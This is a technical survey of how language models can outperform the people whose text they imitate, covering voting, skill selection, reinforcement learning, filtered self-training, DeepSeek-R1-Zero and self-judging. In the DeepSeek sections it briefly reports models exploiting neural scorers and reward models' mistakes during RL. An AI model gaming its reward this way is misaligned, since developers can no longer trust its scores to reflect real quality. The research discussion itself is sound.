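Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the effect of voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways a model can beat every demonstrator. They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts such as where somebody died. The names were fictional, so a pretrained model could not already know the facts. Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts, some correct and the rest naming a wrong entity of the same type. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into paragraphs of text, trained a pretrained language model to reproduce them, and asked it to complete each fact.

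In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right name, and the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' level, in line with Proposition 1. Accuracy rose with the number of experts while each expert's skill stayed the same, which makes this stronger evidence for diversity than the chess comparison.

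Denoising fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer each prompt. Write $g(a \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ comes from expert $a$, and $r_x(f_a)$ for that expert's average reward on it. With two experts, a perfect imitator can transcend them only if

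$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

In words, the expert who writes more on a topic must tend to be the one who is better at it. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 20% of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. Each scores 55% on a test split evenly between the subjects. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% at temperature 1, without a vote. If each writes half of the text in both fields, the expression above is zero and the imitator scores 55%.

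The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert knowledge of only 10% or 1% of the whole. The model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other topics.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) builds selection into the model itself. It fine-tunes separate chess models on the games of individual grandmasters and routes between them, and it performs best with two active at once. The system beat an otherwise identical one whose parts had learned from randomly shuffled games, so keeping the players separate helped, but it did not outperform the players. The individual models scored only around 0.6 against Stockfish's weakest setting, which a grandmaster would beat almost every time.

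Selection doesn't help with a question that no expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine facts from different experts, which they call skill generalisation. For example, one expert may know who wrote the screenplay for a work, and another may know which award that writer received, but neither can say which award the work's screenwriter received. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed facts from two experts. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%.

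More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write the intermediate name before its answer raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate name turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

The paper's theory suggests a result above 34%. A model can memorise the answer to every two-step question, or it can store the single facts and look up two in a row. Storing single facts takes less memory once the two-step examples outnumber the facts by enough to offset the fixed amount of memory needed to combine two look-ups. The experiment had about 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless that fixed amount was very large, a model that tended to learn the more compact solution should have combined facts reliably. The actual model did so only some of the time.

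Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, report a more successful case of generalisation. They withheld the training signal for individual skills from several kinds of model. A chess model with no explicit training in responding to check ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model with that training. Ordinary chess players have this skill, so the result shows that a model can fill a gap in its data, but not whether it can outperform the people who produced the data.

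### Does predicting people take more ability than they have?

Proposition 1 limits the answers that a perfect imitator gives, but such a model may need more ability than any of its demonstrators. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the line only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and must factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, scientists report a result after running an experiment, but the model has to predict the result without running the experiment. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who convincingly portrays a person's errors without being equally prone to them.

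The training loss can therefore keep favouring greater ability after a model reaches human level. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay with a similar argument, adds that some text on the web records the output of machines rather than people. A model would have to play about as well as the chess program Stockfish to predict games between two copies of it well. *Chessformer* (2026), which is unrelated to Zhang's models, cites work in which models reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead, after learning from a strong chess program rather than from people.

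One commenter on Yudkowsky's post disputed the claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human, arguing that brains also predict what they will sense and that neither task has a natural upper limit. Yudkowsky replied that he meant to rebut a narrower belief, that imitating human text cannot produce abilities that people lack. Others pointed out that an ability could lower a model's loss, yet the model may never acquire it. Yudkowsky's own example shows this, since he accepts in the post that a language model will not learn to factor large numbers by reading lists of them.

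Language models surpassed people at prediction early on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess successive tokens of web pages. The participants were right 29% of the time on average, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They could not tell how much of this was because people struggled with the way models divide text, and how much was a side effect of excluding the other tokens.

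Models of that period predicted text better than people did, but were still worse at writing code and answering questions. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that their lead in prediction may come from a larger store of general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) directly test the actress comparison in *Playing Dumb*, using Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of players at whatever rating the user selects. They chose more than a million positions where the model blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy on average, and the accuracy hardly changed with the setting. If the weaker play came from missing knowledge, the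 internal state should have contained less information about the position at low settings.

The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on internal states from the highest setting. Maia-2's internal state thus retains much of the information needed for stronger moves even when the model imitates weak players. The training targets were all moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, so the recovered skill does not exceed the model's own best play. Those targets also gave the output layer information that ordinary imitation does not provide. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

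Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason to think that imitation limits what a model can compute, but it does not show that the model will use its extra ability to give better answers. A perfect predictor of the demonstrators who disagreed about Australia's capital still answers "Sydney" 30% of the time at temperature 1, even if its internal state identifies the right city.

### Which human levels can imitation pass?

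A model that only imitates people can fairly easily outperform the average person it imitates. Lowering the sampling temperature is enough if the most common answers are right more often than the average person is. The model can also outperform the average person at temperature 1 when people write mostly about what they know.

A model that only imitates people can also outperform the best of them, though under narrower conditions. The people must make different errors, or they must know about different subjects and tend to write about the ones they know. The chess experiment shows a model outperforming the players it imitates when they are rated up to 1300. It provides no example with strong players, whose remaining errors may be more alike.

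Voting and selection cannot reach the combined standard, which takes the best answer that anyone gave to each question. Changing the temperature rescales probabilities but leaves a probability of zero at zero. On a question the demonstrators have answered, a perfect imitator can therefore give only answers that at least one of them might have given. Generalisation can pass this standard on new questions, as the two-step test shows on a small scale. The experts in that test held all the necessary facts between them, though, so two of them talking to each other could have answered every question.

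The highest standard is the best performance that people could recognise as good, even if no one could produce it. None of these experiments reaches it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. If a model produces an answer that no demonstrator would have written, the imitation loss penalises it equally whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

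## How can feedback on answers take a model past its demonstrations?

Unlike the imitation loss, a reward can distinguish a discovery from a mistake, provided a person or a program can recognise the better answer. Recognising a better answer is often much easier than producing one. Many people who could not finish a hard sudoku can check a finished one by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Li and Liu note that in mathematics and programming, too, judging whether an answer is correct is easier than writing an ideal demonstration.

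Jiang and colleagues make the contrast precise by writing SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model samples an answer and receives a reward only if it matches the demonstration exactly. A correct answer in different words gets no reward. Ordinary RL scores answers on quality instead, so it can reward an answer that no demonstrator wrote.

### The target that a reward defines

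RL for language models usually balances two aims, a high reward and a small distance from a reference model $p_0$, which is often the base model. For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. Putting both terms under one logarithm reveals the solution:

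$$\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{q(y)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$. The best distribution is therefore $q^*$, which is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. SPIN's second player follows the same formula, but its scores measure how closely an answer resembles the demonstrations.

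A reward can raise the probability of the right answer even where majority voting fails. When one person in ten is right and the rest share a misconception, a perfect imitator gives the right answer 10% of the time. Suppose a verifier gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The right answer's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^4 = 5.46$ and the wrong answer's stays at 0.9, so the right answer's probability rises to $5.46 / 6.36$, or about 86%.

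The result depends on the starting probability and on the penalty:

| Right answer's starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the formula gives the odds

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\, e^{(R(a) - R(b))/\beta}$$

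A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the odds against it. If the odds are 9 to 1 against and the reward advantage is 1, this happens when $\beta$ falls below 0.46. Li and Liu point out that crossing such a threshold can make a model's behaviour appear to change suddenly, although the formula only reweights answers the model could already give.

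The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in SFT, so the penalty for dropping a bad answer is small. In the example of Australia's capital, SFT gives an infinite loss to a model that never answers "Sydney". If the reference model gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%, dropping it under the new objective adds a penalty of only $\beta \log(1/0.7)$, or 0.09 at $\beta = 0.25$, and raises the average reward by 0.3.

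If the reference model and the reward never change, $q^*$ is a fixed target, though not a human one. It changes when developers replace the reference with the newly trained model and train again. Each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by the same factor, so after a second round at $\beta = 0.25$ the right answer in the example has a probability of 99.7%. Repeated replacement gradually removes the penalty's restraint, but it cannot raise the zero in the last row of the table.

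### Early results with human judges

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this objective to summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the reward from people's choices between pairs of summaries, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with video clips. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset and to those from much larger models that had gone through SFT alone.

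The people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries, so the comparison was with ordinary internet users rather than skilled editors. Still, the result shows that judges' choices can guide a model to write better summaries than the human-written ones SFT trains it to imitate.

### Filtered self-training

A simpler method needs no penalty and no new loss. Filtered self-training repeats three steps:

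1. The model attempts every problem in a training set, often several times.
2. A verifier discards the attempts with wrong answers.
3. SFT trains a model on the remaining attempts, and that model begins the next round.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the target in round $t$ is

$$q_t(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, p_t(y \mid x)$$

The target is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. The reward-tilted distribution becomes the same thing as $\beta$ approaches zero. The loss is still the SFT loss, but the target changes because the model generates a new dataset in every round.

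If the model fit its training data perfectly, one round would be enough for every problem it had solved at least once. Later rounds help because skills carry over between problems. Training on easier problems may let the model solve some harder ones, and those solutions then go into the next dataset.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. People supplied only the questions, their correct answers and a few worked examples for the prompt (ten for the common-sense test). The model wrote out its reasoning for each training question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

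They also added a way for the model to learn from failures. When it got a question wrong, they told it the right answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there. If it succeeded, they added the reasoning to the dataset without the hint. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
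|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| SFT on final answers, without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within half a percentage point of a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times as large and fine-tuned on the answers. Human accuracy on the test is 89%. In a small comparison, crowdworkers were 74% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above human-written ones than the reverse. Zelikman and colleagues see this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from paid contributors, not as evidence of human-level explanation. That difficulty is itself a reason to collect judgements instead of demonstrations.

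### Why an unsolved problem teaches nothing

STaR stopped improving when it stopped solving new training problems. The gradient of its average reward, which is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, shows why:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the model's reasoning on problem $i$, $\hat y_i$ is its answer and $y_i$ is the correct one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a problem adds nothing to the sum if every attempt at it fails. Rejecting wrong answers, however many, gives the model no hint of the right one.

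Hints helped most clearly when Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Hints were much less useful on GSM8K, where they yielded solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems. In total, STaR found usable solutions to 28.7% of those problems and learned nothing directly from the rest.

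In practice, a low probability of success can be as bad as zero. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. At a success rate of 1% the chance is 28%, and at 0.01% it is 0.3%. The reward-tilted distribution can raise even a 0.01% success rate to 69%, but only in a calculation over every possible answer, whereas training uses only the answers that the model samples.

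Drawing many more samples also has a drawback. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature led to correct answers through faulty reasoning more often, and models trained on those samples did worse.

### Does the model's own work teach better than people's?

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested filtered self-training on larger models and compared it with training on human demonstrations. Their method, ReST-EM, generated 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems in the APPS dataset. It checked the final MATH answers against the known ones and ran the programs against test cases. It kept at most ten passing solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Each round then fine-tuned Google's original PaLM 2 model on the solutions it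 kept.

Accuracy on new problems rose by 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the test and the size of the model, and both sizes scored higher than they did after SFT on human-written solutions. The biggest gains came on problems that the untrained model solved between 25% and 75% of the time; harder problems yielded fewer correct samples.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the largest model reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Drawing three times as many solutions in a single round gave 40.3%, less than two ordinary rounds. On APPS, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the verifier's feedback was still having an effect, but the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small problem set, since APPS had about a third as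 many problems as MATH and did worse after the first round.

The first comparison with human data was uneven because the model could supply ten solutions to a problem, while the dataset had only one. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved and compared training on one human solution to each with training on one model solution to each. The model's solutions still gave better results.

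Model-written solutions can be better training data than human-written ones without being better mathematics. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems. It scored 41.3% before this training, 43.4% after training on human-written solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions. They attribute part of the gap to familiarity. Before the training, Mistral-7B already gave higher probability to text by language models than to text by people. Asking GPT-4 to add detail often made its solutions less useful as training data.

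Training on wording familiar to the model may also limit the damage to its other skills. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on human solutions to algebra problems from MATH, its GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4%. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems instead raised it to 55.3%. A model trained on text close to its own style can therefore outperform one trained on correct human demonstrations, because it learns more easily from such text.

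### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea further in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to RL with no demonstrations in between. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, justify this with an argument much like SPIN's. They write that making models copy human reasoning caps their performance at the level of the examples and prevents them from exploring better, non-human ways of thinking. They add in the supplement that human-written solutions often leave out the steps where the writer reflects on the work and checks it.

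Training started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The model was prompted to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each inside its own markers, with no advice on how to reason. The reward depended on two rule-based checks. The first checked the answer, either by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the model's program on test cases. The second checked that the response used the markers correctly.

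Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because models in large-scale RL learn to exploit such scorers. They also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to check automatically.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

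$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. When all 16 responses have the same formatting and only one is right, its $A_i$ is 3.9 and that of each other response is −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, as in STaR.

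The target changed as the model learned from fresh samples of its own answers and as its latest version became the new reference model every 400 steps. The KL coefficient of 0.001 was too small to keep the model close to the reference for long. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million responses.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The table adds other tests and two related models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained from the same base model with conventional SFT and RL, and DeepSeek-R1 is the later version the company built for users.

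| | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 37.8% (average competitor) |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% | |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 50 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 81.2% (experts with web access) |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | |

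R1-Zero easily beat the average competitor on the AIME, but that average doesn't show how well the best competitors did. It scored below the experts who set the human baseline on the science questions. Comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 is more useful for judging demonstrations, because both models were trained from the same base. However, DeepSeek-V3 also had some RL and its developers wanted a general assistant, so demonstrations may not be the only reason the two models' results differ.

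Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the results. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared sequences of ten words or word pieces with the tests, though it acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived. The base model's data ended in July 2024, before the Chinese olympiad took place, and R1-Zero did even better on that olympiad than on the AIME. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, while human participants averaged 6.2.

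R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. Words that signal reconsideration, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became much more common after step 8,000. Training directly rewarded only the correct answers that these habits helped to produce.

The model had still learned a great deal from people. Its pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this data let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. People also supplied many of the questions and their reference answers. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that fine-tuning doesn't need demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether RL gave the model new abilities or made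 existing ones reliable.

R1-Zero had faults that its reward did not penalise. Its output was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. It was also a poor general assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model to judge answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0% of its own.

To fix this, DeepSeek brought demonstrations back. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten versions. The resulting model scored higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, at 50.1%, but well below it on AIME, at 59.0%. A round of RL then raised its AIME accuracy to 74.0%.

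DeepSeek then used filtered self-training to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and finished with more RL to produce R1. Most of the model's ability to solve hard problems came from feedback, though the demonstrations made it more pleasant to use.

### SPIN with a moving target

SPIN's developers left the changing target to future work. *Recipe*, in the documentation for the open-source RL library verl, describes one way to build it. In this online version of SPIN, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a rule picks a better one and a worse one. Training with a DPO loss then favours the better answer. Developers can update the reference model at regular intervals.

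The example in the documentation trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, where the rule can check the final answer. The comparison uses no human-written solutions. This removes the flaw that made SPIN worsen a model that was right more often than its data, because the rule ranks a right answer above a wrong one whether the model starts at 50% or 90% accuracy.

This feedback still provides little signal when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. If a model is right with probability $p$, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% at $p = 0.8$ and 2% at $p = 0.99$. The probability is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, where the model has nothing to learn from.

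verl presents the recipe as a step past the ceiling of human-annotated data, but publishes no scores for it. Its resemblance to SPIN is also partly a matter of name. With the demonstrations gone and a verifier choosing the winner, the method is online preference training, and the new information comes from the verifier rather than from the contest between two versions of the model.

### The limit set by the reward

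The odds formula also shows how the reward sets a new ceiling. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model does. For example, a reward that checks only the final number cannot favour a sound solution over one that reaches the right number by luck.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of multiple-choice questions, always reaching the correct answer, and guesses among five options on the rest. Filtering for correct answers keeps 10 sound attempts and about 18 guesses out of every 100, so only about 36% of the reasoning in the filtered dataset is sound.

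Repeated filtering makes this error less common. If the model takes the same mixture of habits to new questions, a second round raises the share of sound solutions to 74% and a third to 93%, because guesses fail four times out of five. Filtering does not reduce a flaw that passes every time. Singh and colleagues left STaR's hints out of ReST-EM because, in early tests, the hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

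A reward that favors wrong answers is worse than one that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, RL trains the model towards the error as strongly as it would have trained it towards the correct answer.

How far feedback can take a model depends on the verifier that judges its answers. With human judges, the limit is the best answer that people can recognise. A program that tests software or checks formal proofs can accept solutions that no person would have found or could easily follow. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take machines past human ability on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for people.

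DeepSeek-R1's developers are much less confident about tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can score the result. For these tasks, the model learned from human-annotated data and from reward models trained on preferences from DeepSeek-V3. The developers used those preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps the model began to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

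## Can a model improve by judging its own answers?

A model that judges its own answers lacks the outside information used by the verifiers described so far, such as an answer key, a test suite or people's preferences. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out that self-improvement seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model's answers depend only on the prompt, its parameters and chance, so they contain no facts about the world that the model lacked.

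One proposed explanation is that the improvement comes from additional computation. A student who makes a mistake in long division can find it by multiplying back, without learning anything new. Similarly, a model may have enough information to recognise a wrong answer and still produce it.

### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model is right on 50% of its attempts. When it judges them, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted answers faithfully would gain 25 percentage points. If the original model had also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, only 50% of the accepted answers would be right, and the gain would be zero.

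For a model with accuracy $p$ that accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the gain is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The gain is positive only if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones ($a > b$) and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The judge can still be inaccurate. For example, one that accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 50% to 67%.

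Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of a model $f$'s answers, and let $\hat u_g(x,y)$ be the score that a judge $g$ gives to answer $y$. A weight function $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f), \qquad f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x, y))$$

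Self-improvement is the case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The definition measures the judge's contribution before training, which separates it from side effects of fine-tuning. Song and colleagues found that some models gained more from training than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to put answers in the format the test required.

They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. The table shows the effect of the example's judge on models with different starting accuracies.

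| Starting accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64% |

### Where models have a gap

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model judge each answer once. They tried several ways of judging. In one, the model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was the score. In another, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10.

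On school and competition mathematics, nearly all of these methods gave the smallest models no gain, even though those models solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the judge reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, a more capable judge widened the gap and a more capable answerer narrowed it, because better models make errors that are harder to spot.

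*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports a size threshold. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned right answers into wrong ones when revising them, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. A 4-billion-parameter model improved through self-training on logic puzzles with two or three characters but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. The paper notes that other researchers have seen models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters improve, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

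Models can fail to judge their own answers well even on tasks that are easy to check in principle, such as sudoku. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudokus. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting answers by its own judgement raised this by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from selection. Song and colleagues suspect that most models have seen checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus, so smaller models cannot reason well enough to apply the rules.

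Models also tend to score their own answers too highly. In the same experiments, every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar bias when models revise their own text, and reports that correcting answers without outside feedback can make them worse. Inflated scores do no harm if a threshold can still separate right answers from wrong ones, but there is no gap if a model gives full marks to both.

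Combining judging methods can help because they often disagree. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the better of two methods alone gave a gap of 5.3 points, while keeping only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

### Why repeated judging runs out

If the judge in the first example made fresh, independent errors in every round, each round would triple the odds of a right answer, and accuracy would go from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. Real models stop improving much sooner. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this took no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

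A likely reason is that many of the judge's errors are consistent. Suppose the judge always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers. After the first round, the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, so a second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 75%. For the process to continue, training would also have to improve the judge.

The rounds also reduced the variety of the model's answers. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model was more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but solved fewer questions when given many. Song and colleagues think the judge may reject rare right answers, which leaves the model to settle on a wrong one.

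### Knowing a fact and recognising it

Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, but no Qwen-2 model improved by as much as one percentage point when it selected answers by its own judgement.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can often recognise facts they cannot recall. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they forgot how to state it sooner than how to verify it.

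The same pattern appeared in larger commercial models tested on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. By the formula above, a judge with those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

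That calculation assumes the model rejects its own mistakes as readily as the wrong scores the researchers supplied. Its own mistakes are probably harder to reject, because it produced them as the most likely answers. This would explain why the gap was large in Davidson's tests and tiny in Song's, though Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement.

They also found that models judge answers less reliably after facts change. When they replaced the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both. Such a model cannot use its own judgement to remove the outdated answer. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. Both models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later.

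### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on the answers that score highest under a measure computed from the model itself. They call the measure a self-reward, $r_{\text{self}}$. A fully sharpened model gives

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, $\log p_0(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. A model can easily compute this for a given answer. Its probabilities also determine which answer scores highest, but finding that answer can be computationally intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

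In the earlier chess example, a model choosing one character at a time missed the queen move, at 40%, in favour of one of three knight moves at 20% each. Sharpening compares whole moves. With the KL-penalised objective from the last section and this self-reward, the best distribution is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

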